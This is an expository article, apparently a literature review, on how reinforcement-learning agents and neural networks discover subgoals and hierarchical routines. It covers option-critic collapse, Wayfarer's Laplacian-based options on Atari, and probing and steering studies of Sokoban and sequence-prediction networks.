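DD stands for "diverse density", and P(s) is the share of a run's steps that the agent spent in state s. Suppose three successful ten-step runs each pass through a doorway once, and two failed runs of the same length never leave the first room. The doorway scores 0.1³ = 0.001, while any square that at least one successful run missed scores 0. But the goal also scores 0.001, and the starting square, which all five runs visit once, scores 0.00081, so the measure reduces the number of candidates but does not single out the doorway.

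A more serious problem is that the agent must already have reached the goal several times, which the subgoal was supposed to help it do. In 2002, Stolle and Precup partly avoided this problem by looking for states that an agent visits repeatedly while solving many different tasks. In the same year, Menache and colleagues published Q-Cut, which looks for the weakest set of connections whose removal would separate a starting state from a goal. If two rooms of five by five squares share one doorway, cutting one connection at the doorway separates them, while cutting straight across a room means removing five.

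Once the agent has a bottleneck, it receives a pseudo-reward of 1 for arriving there. The option ends on arrival, so it has a real end-state. The designers supply both the idea that bottlenecks make good subgoals and a way to recognise when two situations are the same state. Recognising this is easy on a grid but very hard in a video game, where the exact same picture may rarely recur.

### Learning both levels from task reward

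Designers can also leave undefined what makes a good subgoal and let the task reward shape everything. Bacon, Harb and Precup did this in 2017 with the option-critic architecture. Each of its options, or routines, has a policy and a termination function with adjustable parameters, and learning changes all of these parameters to increase the task reward. If useful routines make a task easier, one might expect them to form without further help.

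Early work with such agents reported that the options often collapsed, leaving the agent without a functioning hierarchy. Some options shrank to a single action, so the upper level was choosing every movement. In other cases, one option handled the whole task, so the upper level had nothing left to choose.

The value formula for options shows how the shrinking can happen. When an agent arrives in state s′ while running option o, the return it can expect is

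U = (1 − β) × Q(s′, o) + β × V(s′)

where β is the probability that the option stops there, Q(s′, o) is the expected return from carrying on with it, and V(s′) is the expected return from handing control back to the upper level. If the upper level always picks the option with the highest Q, then V(s′) is that highest value and can never be below Q(s′, o). Raising β therefore never lowers U, and it raises U whenever some other option looks even slightly better. Suppose that eight options are equally good in some state and the agent's estimates of them differ only by chance. The current option has the highest estimate one time in eight. In the other seven cases stopping seems to pay, and learning pushes β towards 1.

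The takeover starts when one option happens to do slightly better early on. The upper level then picks it more often, so it gets more training and improves further, while the others hardly run at all. Nothing limits how much of the task a single option can learn.

Reward alone cannot prevent either kind of collapse, because the best flat policy earns at least as much as any hierarchy, and a single option can carry out that policy. A hierarchy can help an agent learn faster and reuse what it has learned, but neither benefit adds to the reward for the current task.

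Designers can stop the shrinking by penalizing the agent for every switch. In the example with eight options, a penalty larger than the chance differences would keep the current option running. Designers can also impose a time limit or a fixed probability of stopping at each step, as Klissarov and colleagues describe. But then the length of the routines depends largely on a number the designers picked.

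### Managers and workers

Feudal methods, which Dayan and Hinton introduced in 1993, keep the levels distinct by giving them different rewards. An upper level, the manager, sets a subgoal, and a lower level, the worker, receives a pseudo-reward for reaching it. In FeUdal Networks, a 2017 version, the manager set goals in terms of features the network had learned, and it learned from the task reward which goals to set. The worker cannot as easily take over the whole task, because what it has to do depends on the manager's latest subgoal.

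This creates a different difficulty, because both levels learn at once. Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, explain that the worker receives instructions that keep changing, while the manager directs a worker whose abilities keep changing. If the manager tells the worker to go through a doorway too early, it may learn that such instructions are useless, even though the worker could follow them a little later. Some earlier methods relabel such failures. If the manager asked for one place and the worker reached another, the agent stores the episode as though the manager had asked for the place the worker reached, so old experience fits the worker's present behaviour better.

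Srivastava and Jerath instead give the manager an extra reward for choosing subgoals with predictable results. Their method estimates how widely the worker's positions would scatter after a fixed number of steps and penalises wide scatter. For example, if the worker only sometimes gets through a narrow doorway, the manager would send it to a nearby junction in the hallway. A method that used only the map would choose the doorway. The better subgoal can therefore depend on the worker's current skill as well as on the environment. The designers still fix the two levels and the interval between instructions.

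An agent also can't learn from task reward until it receives some. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores a maze of rooms full of traps and must make about 70 correct decisions to reach the first key. An agent that moves more or less at random will almost never get there, and until it does, neither a manager nor an option-critic has any reward to learn from. This is the main reason for seeking subgoals in something other than reward.

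### Wayfarer and the shape of experience

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents an agent called Wayfarer that derives its options, or routines, from the order in which it encounters situations. Some situations follow one another often, like two spots in the same room, while others are connected only by a rare passage. A routine that crosses such a passage is probably useful whatever the task.

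The mathematical tool for this is the graph Laplacian. Let w(s, s′) be a number that is larger the more directly two states are connected, and collect these numbers in a table W. Let D be a table with each state's total on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Laplacian is

L = D − W

Now give every state s a number u(s), and let u be the list of these numbers. The Laplacian measures how abruptly they change between neighbouring states:

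uᵀLu = sum of w(s, s′) × (u(s) − u(s′))², over all connected pairs

The smoothest list gives every state the same number, which is useless for telling them apart. The next smoothest must vary, because its numbers have to balance around zero and have a fixed overall size. Its largest difference falls where the fewest connections cross, which keeps the sum small. Further lists pick out finer divisions. These lists are the eigenvectors of L.

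A tiny example shows the effect. Take two rooms of three states each. Every state connects to the other two in its room, and one state in each room also connects through the doorway. With all weights equal to 1, and the largest number scaled to 1, the second eigenvector is

1, 1, 0.56 | −0.56, −1, −1

where the bar marks the doorway. Neighbours in the same room differ by at most 0.44, but the two states on either side of the doorway differ by 1.12. Nobody told the calculation that there was a doorway. It followed from the connections.

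Wayfarer turns each list into two pseudo-rewards, one for increasing u and one for decreasing it:

r⁺ = u(later screen) − u(current screen), and r⁻ = −r⁺

The later screen comes three steps after the earlier one. In the example, an option with the reward r⁺ gains 2 by going from the far end of the right-hand room to the far end of the left-hand one. Pacing back and forth earns nothing because the gains and losses cancel.

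An Atari game has far too many screens for a table, so Wayfarer trains a neural network to estimate u from the picture. The network learns to give similar numbers to screens that are close together in time, while keeping its outputs different from one another. However, the player doesn't control everything that changes slowly. In *Freeway*, where the player crosses a road, the smoothest output tracked the two slowest cars, so an option would have been rewarded for the movement of traffic. Lintunen and Machado therefore also train part of the network to predict which action the agent took between two screens, which favours information about things the agent can influence. With this addition, the smoothest output tracked the player's position on the road.

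### How the representation and the options improve each other

Wayfarer has three networks that learn at the same time. The first estimates the numbers u. The second uses them to learn ten options, two for each of five lists. The third and main network learns from the game's score and chooses among the ten options and the 18 elementary joystick actions.

At first the agent acts randomly and sees only a small part of the game, so its numbers describe only that part. But even this crude map gives the options a direction, towards the edge of what the agent has seen. The new screens it finds there change the map, which gives the options new directions. In *Private Eye*, in which a detective searches a town for clues and stolen goods, the option for the smoothest list at first moved at random. After 6% of the training, it could take the detective to a gun that matters for the case. Reaching the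 gun with elementary actions takes around 600 correct decisions. Later in training, one option could navigate streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes of play.

The researchers produced these long journeys by switching off the rule that ends an option, so that they could watch what each option had learned. During training, every option has a 0.2 probability of stopping at each step, wherever the agent is. An option therefore lasts five steps on average, about a third of a second of play, and has only about a 1% chance of lasting more than 20 steps. For the agent to make a long journey during normal play, the main network has to repeatedly choose the same option or another that goes the same way.

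Wayfarer also does not detect when an option is complete. In the six-state example, the reward runs out in the left-hand room, so the option leads towards that room. But it is just as likely to stop halfway as at the end, and reaching the room does not count as finishing. By the definitions used here, these options are subroutines with a preferred direction but no proper end-state.

The main network also learns to do without options. When the agent starts an option, its memory records the option for the first step and the elementary action taken for each later step. From these records, the main network learns the value of single actions along the option's route, so the agent gradually becomes able to follow the route without the option. In one run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, Lintunen and Machado counted how often the network preferred an option to an elementary action in each room. Choosing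 at random would give 10 in 28, or 36%. The network strongly preferred options soon after the agent discovered a room, and mostly turned to elementary actions as the room became familiar.

This resembles what Liu and Jing recommend, and it means a fully trained Wayfarer may show little sign of the options it needed while learning.

### Ten hard games

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games on which progress has been unusually slow. They used the same settings for all ten, with five runs per game and 200 million frames per run. The table compares Wayfarer's median scores with those of a person, Rainbow and IQN (two flat agents from which it takes many components), and DreamerV3, which also learns from experience generated by a model of the game.

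| Game | Random play | Human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider* | 364 | 16,927 | 17,143 | 18,866 | 33,864 | 5,168 |
| *Freeway* | 0 | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 33.5 | 33.7 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 |
| *Pitfall!* | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | −41 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| *Pong* | −20.7 | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.5 | 20.1 |
| *Private Eye* | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 172 | 39,990 | 40,468 |
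| *Skiing* | −17,098 | −4,337 | −14,734 | −16,085 | −29,924 | −29,730 |
| *Solaris* | 1,236 | 12,327 | 2,111 | 1,867 | 5,859 | 1,870 |
| *Surround* | −10.0 | 6.5 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,188 | 0 | 692 | 0 | 1,625 |

As one would expect, Wayfarer gains most in games where rewards are rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, it scores thousands, while the flat agents score almost nothing because they hardly ever find a reward. In *Beam Rider*, a shooting game with plenty of rewards, it does much worse than any of the other agents. In *Skiing*, it does worse than random play.

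On a scale where random play scores 0 and a person scores 1, Wayfarer averages 0.54 over the ten games, with a median of 0.69. It scores higher than the flat agents Rainbow and IQN and about the same as DreamerV3. These comparisons are inexact because Rainbow and IQN played under somewhat easier conditions, and DreamerV3 gathered its experience from several copies of the game at once.

*Pitfall!* is perhaps the most instructive case. After a fifth of the training, Wayfarer had one option that crossed a deadly puddle, another that jumped over holes and climbed back out whenever the agent fell in, and a third that travelled underground. These routines are impressive because nobody had told the agent about puddles or ladders, but it never learned to use them to achieve a positive score.

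Two of the routines also worked in unfamiliar rooms. Lintunen and Machado placed the agent in other rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* when it had seen only the first. One option still moved right and climbed down ladders, while another still moved left along ropes. Both avoided the deadly skulls. The researchers selected these two options as illustrations and call such evidence anecdotal, so it doesn't show how often options transfer.

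### Why the hierarchy helps

To test whether Wayfarer's scores came from its other components, Lintunen and Machado trained versions with parts missing, for 100 million frames and with three runs per game. The full agent's median score was 2.51 times that of a version without options, and its mean score was 1.21 times as high. Options therefore help, but the size of the benefit depends a good deal on whether one uses the median or the mean to summarize such different games.

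Another version used options only to explore. It sometimes followed a randomly chosen option, but never learned which option was valuable in which situation. It did about as well as the full agent in the games that are hardest to explore, but worse overall. Part of that shortfall came from its cruder method of random exploration. When both versions used the cruder method, learning the value of options seemed to bring only a slight improvement. Options may therefore help Wayfarer mostly by taking it to places it would not otherwise reach.

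In 2019, Ofir Nachum and colleagues traced much of the benefit of hierarchy to better exploration. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) supports the same explanation with a different kind of agent. The researchers trained a two-level agent on NetHack, a dungeon game that people need tens of thousands of turns to win. They supplied five rewards: for revealing new parts of the map, returning to a higher floor, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience. The upper level sets a weight for each reward and decides how long, from 1 to 128 steps, the lower level tries to maximise the weighted sum.

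The usual argument for two levels is that the upper one can take more distant rewards into account. Matthews and colleagues tested this by varying γ, the discount factor for later rewards. A reward 500 steps away keeps 78% of its value if γ is 0.9995, and less than 1% if γ is 0.99. A flat agent improved as γ rose to 0.9995, and its performance collapsed at higher values, so distant rewards do matter in this game. But the hierarchical agent performed about equally well across the range of γ for its upper level. Even with an upper-level γ close to 0.99, which gave distant rewards less weight than the lower level did, it beat the flat agent with a γ of 0.9995.

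They conclude that the advantage came from exploration. The agent could try many mixtures of rewards and change the mixture during a game, which gave it a wide variety of behaviour. It was the only agent that regularly explored both early branches of the dungeon. It learned more slowly than the flat agents at first and overtook them only after about five billion steps. The evidence comes from a single game, and the researchers couldn't run most other hierarchical methods for the 40 billion steps of their main experiment.

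This agent discovers only when to pursue each aim, not the aims themselves. Some of the benefit came from the rewards alone, because a flat agent given a fixed reward for returning to higher floors also entered one of the side branches much more often than a flat agent without that reward.

### Subgoals that ignore most of the scene

Wayfarer's options lack end-states, and people supplied the five rewards for NetHack. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) describes an agent that finds subgoals it can recognise. Many earlier methods define a subgoal as a complete state, which the paper treats as a weakness. A cook with such a subgoal would have to get the sugar into the cup and also put everything else in the kitchen back where it was the first time the sugar went in. If ten irrelevant objects could each be in either of two places, the cook would need 1,024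 subgoals for the same achievement.

Their agent estimates how novel each situation is and waits for a moment when novelty rises well above its average. It then compares that moment with the least novel situations shortly before or after it to find which parts of the screen account for the difference. In the simplest version, it replaces one part at a time with what was there at the less novel moment and checks whether the novelty drops sharply. The new subgoal consists only of the parts that account for the difference.

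From then on, a test for those parts defines the subgoal, gives the pseudo-reward and ends the option. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, one test checked whether the player had entered a particular room, and another whether the player was near the skulls with a sword. A typical test responded to about 71 states, including states in other rooms.

Bagaria and colleagues compared this agent with two flat agents and with a version whose subgoals had to match the whole picture. Their agent finished with the highest score in all three environments, two small grid worlds and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The whole-picture version beat the better flat agent, which also sought out novelty, in only one of the three. The whole-picture version had the same levels and the same way of identifying interesting moments, so apparently hierarchy and curiosity were not enough, and the subgoals also had to leave out irrelevant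 details.

The agent still had considerable help with seeing. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a separate network that other researchers had trained on photographs divided the screen into objects. The designers also supplied the measure of novelty and the thresholds for what counted as a spike and as a match. Some of the subgoals were useless, such as those that depended on where a moving enemy was. Novelty is also a built-in reward, much like the one that kept Singh and colleagues' worm-eating agents searching.

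### Options inside options

All the agents described so far have one level of options above the elementary actions. AgentOWL, which Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026) present in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, can have several. It learns an option for each of a series of goals, and every option can call options learned earlier. Those can call still earlier ones, until one issues an elementary action.

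Each new option gives the agent more to try in the next task, so AgentOWL plans to reduce trial and error. It learns a model that predicts which goals will hold after an option ends, without predicting the movements in between. The agent can then test a plan of two or three options in simulation before trying it in the game, which can take hundreds of steps. The model consists of short programs that a language model writes, and the agent adjusts each program's weight by comparing its predictions with what happens.

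When no existing option reaches a new goal, the language model proposes a starting point from the subgoals that the agent can already achieve. If the goal is to fill a cup, it might propose holding the cup first. The agent then learns a new option for filling a cup that it already holds.

Learning several layers at once brings back the problem of managers and workers, because each improvement in a lower option changes what happens when a higher option uses it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues therefore don't train an option on episodes that involved a sub-option that was unreliable and had little practice. In most of their tests, the agent mastered fewer options or needed more experience without this rule.

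AgentOWL mastered more goals than the flat agents in three Atari games and in a simulation of a robot arm that stacks blocks. One experiment shows how its layers depend on each other. The researchers erased all of a trained agent's policies but kept its model, then rewarded it only for reaching the key in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The options for reaching places on the way to the key regained much of their performance, while those for places elsewhere stayed poor. Rewarding the agent for reaching the key had therefore also retrained its options for the subgoals along the way.

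The agent could also combine its routines in new situations. In the block task, the researchers held back one of the 16 starting layouts during training. AgentOWL succeeded in all 100 attempts on that layout by combining an option for lifting the red block with one for placing it on the green block. A flat agent succeeded in 73% of attempts.

However, AgentOWL received its goals from outside. For the Atari games, the researchers chose several rooms, made touching each object in them a goal, and sorted the goals by difficulty. For the blocks, a language model wrote the list, from lifting a block to building a tower of three. The agent also received the positions of objects instead of raw pictures. It still did better than the flat agents when the goals came in random order, but Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail at a hard goal if it hasn't first learned the easier ones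 that lead up to it. The agent did work out for itself which routines to use for each goal and how to carry them out.

### How far discovery goes

Agents can discover useful routines without a list of goals. Wayfarer does this from raw images, using the same settings for ten very different games, which is much stronger evidence than finding a doorway in a grid world. But the number of options (ten) and their average length (five steps) were still chosen by hand, and the experiments that removed parts of the system didn't vary either number. They therefore don't show whether the routines would survive large changes to these settings, as a general principle would require.

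Klissarov and colleagues warn that finding the structure of a problem can take more experience and computation than solving the problem directly with a flat agent. Similarly, in the earlier calculation with two rooms, a subgoal started to save information only at the second task. But in tasks like *Montezuma's Revenge*, a flat agent may not solve even the first task, so a routine can be worth learning immediately. Matthews and colleagues note that flat methods remain by far the most common choice for agents that learn by acting.

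AgentOWL can learn to use more than two levels, but only with goals supplied from outside. Wayfarer and the agent with abstract subgoals find their own aims, but stop at one level of options. None of these agents does both, which would require inventing new subgoals while the routines beneath them are still changing and while each addition increases the number of choices at the level above.

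## Networks trained without any built-in hierarchy

Wayfarer and AgentOWL had a level for options before they learned anything, but most neural networks have no such level. If subgoals appear in a network without one, they did not come from the architecture, although they may have come from the reward or the training examples.

### A network that makes coffee

An early dispute about this concerned a network that makes instant coffee. At the time, most models of everyday action had a separate unit for each routine. A unit for making coffee activated a unit for adding sugar, which activated units for smaller actions such as picking up a spoon. The psychologists Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice had published a coffee-making model of this kind in 2000. It also had goal units that controlled when activity could pass from one level to the next.

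In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, Botvinick and Plaut (2004) saw several problems with models that have a built-in hierarchy of units. One is how anyone could learn the units. A learner would have to know where a routine begins and ends before setting aside a unit for it, but people often work out those boundaries from what they already know about the sequence. Another problem is how to represent variations of a routine, such as when a waiter has three regular customers who take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls. A single unit for adding sugar doesn't capture the difference between the customers, while separate units don't capture how much the versions have in common.

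Their alternative was a recurrent network with 50 units between its inputs and its outputs. The inputs describe the object the network is looking at and the object in its hand. The 19 outputs are actions such as "pour", "pick up" and "look at the spoon". The activity of the 50 middle units at step t is

h(t) = f(A × x(t) + B × h(t − 1))

where x(t) is the input, A and B are tables of connection strengths, and f squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. The network then performs the action whose output unit is most active. Apart from what it can currently see, everything it knows about earlier steps has to be in h(t − 1), the activity left over from the step before.

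The researchers wrote out four versions of making coffee and two of making tea. One coffee sequence has 37 steps, and one tea sequence has 20. The sugar comes from a packet or a bowl, and in coffee it goes in before or after the cream. At each step of training, the network produced an action, and the program adjusted the network's connections according to how far that action was from the correct one. Training also included 267 single-step examples of what can physically be done with the objects. Half of the sequences began with an instruction to make coffee or tea, which was active only during the first step, and the other half had no instruction.

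After 20,000 passes through these examples, the network made no mistakes in 300 test runs. Without an instruction, it made coffee in 55 of 100 runs and tea in the other 45. It served all three customers correctly after being retrained on the waiter's orders.

The sugar routine shows how the network did this without a unit for each routine. Its internal patterns follow almost the same series whether it is sweetening tea or coffee, because the inputs and actions are the same. But the two series differ slightly, which preserves the information about which drink it is making. Once the sugar is in, that difference determines whether the network puts down the spoon and drinks the tea or looks for the cream.

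### What happens when the memory gets noisy

Botvinick and Plaut then added random noise to the 50 middle units after each step. With a little noise, most errors occurred where one subtask ended and another began, and the network usually performed a whole subtask in the wrong place. It might add sugar twice, skip the cream or put cream in tea. People make similar slips when they are distracted.

The offset between the patterns explains these errors. After adding cream, the network is in one of two very similar states, depending on whether the coffee already contains sugar. Noise can push it from one state towards the other, and it then adds sugar again. How often it practised each task also matters. The odds of its putting cream in tea were 0.02 when it had seen tea five times as often as coffee in training, 0.07 when it had seen them equally often, and 0.15 when it had seen coffee five times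 as often.

More noise broke up the subtasks themselves. Actions that did not belong to any completed subtask made up 1% of actions when the noise variance was 0.1, 11% at 0.3 and 58% at 0.5. Some people with brain damage show the same gradual disintegration. As they get worse, omissions account for a growing share of their errors, as they also did in the network.

It also led to a non-obvious prediction. The states "sugar added" and "sugar not added" are most alike in the middle of the cream routine, so noise there should cause more errors than noise at the end, even though the errors appear only at the next transition. Botvinick and Bylsma tested this by interrupting people who were making coffee, and interruptions in the middle of a subtask did cause more errors than interruptions at its end.

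These results are good evidence that nested behaviour does not require a nested structure inside the system, at least for a practised routine. Botvinick and Plaut even write that the system contains no schemas, meaning stored structures that correspond to whole routines. They had originally penalised rapid changes in the middle units, which might have indirectly built in slow, high-level states, but the results were equivalent without the penalty.

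### The objection that the network has no goals

In one noisy run, the network took the lid off the sugar bowl, picked up the spoon and stirred the coffee without adding sugar. It then added cream and drank the coffee. A person could easily make this slip, so it doesn't count against the network as a model of people. But it illustrates that the network had learned what to do next in a familiar sequence. After an error, it tended to fall back into some familiar sequence rather than correct its actions to produce sweetened coffee.

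Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, defend the traditional view that schemas and goals help cause behaviour. Their pancake and spatula example shows what a goal would add. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* also criticises the coffee network for failing to account for goal-directed behaviour, and calls its training implausible. The paper proposes learning from reward to fix both problems.

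Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that their critics had mistaken superficial features of one implementation for basic features of the theory, and had underestimated what recurrent networks can compute. Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*, rejected this reply and objected to several adjustments Botvinick and Plaut had made to the network. But the critics did not reject recurrent networks altogether. Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal (2009), in *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities*, presented one that learns routines and has an interface with a system for deliberate control.

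The reply is right that one network without goals is weak evidence about what other recurrent networks might learn. The coffee network had little need for goals because it was trained on six fixed sequences and only had to keep track of its place in them. A state that stood for "sugar in the cup, however it gets there" would be more useful to a network that had to reach the same result from many different starting points. Researchers can examine a network's internal activity to check whether training produces such states when the network has no place reserved for them.

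### Pushing boxes

One of the best-studied cases is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network on levels that each have four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid, with walls round the edge.

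The network learned by trial and error on 900,000 levels, without being shown any solutions. It lost 0.1 points per step, gained 1 for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing one off again, and gained 10 for finishing the level. Solving a level with four boxes in 60 steps therefore earned 4 + 10 − 6 = 8 points. The points for single boxes give some guidance by rewarding partial progress, but the reward doesn't specify which box to move first or by what route.

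The design, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, has three recurrent layers that each run three times before every move. Every layer keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the grid and applies the same calculation to all squares. This gives the network something like a map, which helps considerably in a game about positions. The design doesn't separate choosing goals from carrying them out.

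Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a plan in these numbers by fitting linear probes, simple readouts that take the activity at a square and predict what will happen there later. The most successful probe predicts the direction in which a box will leave the square, if one ever does. It was over 90% accurate for box movements up to 50 steps ahead.

To see whether the network uses this information, they changed the activity at a square just enough for the probe to give a different direction, and checked whether the box then went that way. They did the same for three other probes:

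| What the probe predicts | Quality of prediction (100 is perfect) | Interventions that worked, average | Interventions that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the player will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average for boxes is lower partly because the network did not follow some bad suggestions. For example, it would not push a box against a wall if the box later had to come away from that wall to reach a target. The best-case figure allows for this by counting a success if any of the alternative directions works. When the researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. The network therefore passed the first of the four tests, in which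 the route is disturbed.

The plan also improves when the network has more time to compute. Giving it six extra rounds of computation before its first move increased its success rate by 4.7%. Without them, it tended to push a box onto a target about four steps too early on levels where a hasty first push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network also often walks in circles, especially at the start of a level, and its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that training favoured this pacing because it delays irreversible moves while the plan improves.

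### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network makes its plan. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. They found that 59 of the 96 channels store future movements. In a channel for "box moves right", a high number at a square means that a box will be pushed to the right when it gets there.

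Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and a target is on square 4. The network first marks "right" next to these objects. Its connections then copy the mark near the box from square to square in the direction of the push, and the mark near the target in the opposite direction. The two lines of marks meet, and squares 1, 2 and 3 all carry the instruction "right". Signals from the box and the target stop the marks from spreading further.

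Other connections start a turn by passing activity from one direction's sheet to another's. These are weaker than the connections that continue straight, so paths tend to turn only when something blocks the way. An obstacle in a path produces negative numbers that travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. When two paths conflict, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other.

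If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network tracks their order by storing the later movement in a separate long-term channel until the first box has passed.

To test whether these channels matter, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from the previous step, leaving only what the network could recompute from the current picture. Erasing the 59 movement channels reduced the success rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Part of the difference is due to the number of channels, but erasing a random 37 of the movement channels still reduced success by 41.3%. In another test, the researchers made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, and the network could then solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on small levels. They analyzed only one trained network in detail, but four others,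 trained independently, had the same kinds of channels and connections.

### Whether a plan of moves contains subgoals

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. Such a sequence can lack subgoals, as the coffee machine's program does, so this definition doesn't settle whether the Sokoban plan has any.

Several things suggest that the network's plan is more than a list of moves. Half of each path grows backwards from the target, so the box's intended position helps determine the moves that get it there. The network also corrects its plan after a disturbance. The strongest part of the plan concerns the boxes rather than the player's steps. To push a box to the right, the player first has to walk round to its left side, and this walk is useful only because of the push that follows.

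However, there is little evidence that the network chooses a box and a target first and then works out how to connect them. The probes for the next box and the next target can predict the choice fairly often, but changing the activity they read rarely changes what the network does. The simplest explanation is that the order of the boxes follows from competition between paths, and that these probes pick up a by-product. (It is also possible that the researchers changed the wrong part of a real choice.)

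The network therefore has end-states, the boxes on their targets, and a plan for reaching them that nobody programmed. In this sense it has means and ends, but it does not clearly have a hierarchy in which one level sets goals for another. Getting boxes onto targets earned points in training, so the network had to discover how to reach these end-states, but not that they were valuable.

### Learning subgoals by predicting someone else

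A network can also learn subgoals from the behaviour of other agents. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the behaviour of agents that were trying to reach a destination. Like the coffee network, these networks learned from examples of correct behaviour, but their examples varied much more.

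The agents had to visit coloured locations in a particular order, avoiding walls and ignoring other colours. Some moved around a simple grid. Others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, so reaching a single colour took many small movements. The positions of the colours and walls changed, so no fixed series of movements led to "blue". The recordings contained each agent's observations and actions, but no rewards or labels showing which colour it was heading for.

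The networks learned to predict each next action and, to a lesser extent, the next observation. The network for the grid was a transformer, the design behind most language models. The one for the ant was a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network. Both are standard types, and neither has separate levels for goals and movements.

Kobayashi and colleagues then fitted a linear probe to predict the agent's current subgoal from the transformer's activity at a single moment. The probe's predictions were uncertain at the start of each stretch, then concentrated on the correct subgoal as the agent moved and its destination became clearer. This makes sense because knowing where an agent is going makes its next step easier to predict, and the subgoal is the most compact explanation of many steps at once.

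They also tested whether such a representation could steer behaviour. For each subgoal g, they trained a small table of numbers, U, to change the activity e in one layer of the network:

e ← e + U⁽ᵍ⁾ × e

The original network's connections stayed fixed. The researchers did use the subgoal labels here, both to train the tables and to decide when to switch from one to the next. When they switched on the tables for, say, blue, red and green in turn, the network usually completed the sequence, even when it was longer than any in its training and had the subgoals in a new order.

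This meets the demanding version of the third test, because a single change in activity produced a whole routine that reached its destination wherever that destination was. The skill of walking round walls to a colour, or of coordinating the ant's legs, must come largely from the frozen network rather than from training the tables, because the tables make only a simple linear change to activity in one layer.

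Interventions worked best near the middle of the network, although the probe could still detect the subgoal in the last layer. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the later layers turn a subgoal into the next movement. If so, changing the subgoal near the end comes too late to have much effect. In this limited sense, a network with no built-in hierarchy had learned to work from goals to movements.

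### A controller that finds the boundaries

The next step was to do without labels. The researchers added a second network, the metacontroller, which produces the steering tables itself. It holds a short code z, a list of numbers that determines which table is active, and updates it at every step:

z(t) = β(t) × new code + (1 − β(t)) × z(t − 1)

The gate β ranges from 0 to 1. A value near 0 keeps the old code, and a value near 1 replaces it with the new one. During training, the metacontroller received the whole recorded sequence as input, including future steps, and learned to produce codes and gate values that made the frozen network predict the agent's actions well.

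Training also penalized the metacontroller, with a weight α, for putting information into new codes. While the gate is closed, the new code has no effect, so the metacontroller can leave it uninformative and avoid the penalty. Suppose an agent walks 30 steps to blue and then 30 to red. An informative new code at every step would incur 60 penalties, but two such codes are enough if "go to blue" and "go to red" already work as units in the frozen network.

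The gate learned to stay almost completely closed and to open briefly when the agent switched to a new subgoal. In the ant recordings, these openings matched the true subgoal boundaries almost perfectly, although the movements were continuous and nobody had marked the boundaries. Training used no separate penalty for switching, which designers of options often need to keep routines from collapsing. The codes also worked for new layouts and with different switching times.

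Kobayashi and colleagues then used the codes for reinforcement learning. A new policy chose a code whenever the gate opened, and the frozen network carried it out. The tasks were longer, combined subgoals in unfamiliar orders, and gave a reward only after the entire sequence was complete.

Ordinary reinforcement learning applied to the same pretrained network failed. It explores by varying single actions, which gave the network only about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a task, so it almost never received a reward. Choosing whole subgoals makes success much more likely. For example, if there were eight possible subgoals and a task required the right four in a row, random choices would succeed once in 4,096 attempts. With the learned codes, the policy reached a high success rate in both the grid and the ant world, while every alternative tested failed within a million attempts.

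The metacontroller in one of those alternatives had to choose a new code at every step. It also started with a high success rate, but did not learn to improve on it. So better exploration cannot fully explain the advantage here, even though it accounted for most of the benefit in the NetHack experiments. It is much easier to tell which choices led to a reward when it arrives after four choices than when it arrives after hundreds.

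### When both networks learn together

The method worked only because the first network had finished learning and stayed frozen. When the researchers trained both networks together from scratch, the pair still learned to predict actions, but the divisions between subgoals disappeared. For most values of α, the gate opened once at the beginning and then stayed closed. Reinforcement learning with these codes hardly ever succeeded.

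A likely reason is that an easier solution exists when both networks can change. The metacontroller receives the whole future during training, so it can encode the entire journey in one code, and the other network can learn to unpack it. A frozen network can't learn to do this, but it responds to codes for the subgoals it has already learned, so the metacontroller has to use those subgoals. The single code resembles the single option that takes over a whole task in option-critic agents.

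With the frozen network, by contrast, the correct boundaries appeared over a wide range of α, because giving up even one switch made the predictions much worse. The result therefore does not depend on tuning α precisely, though it does depend on learning the behaviour first and then learning to control it.

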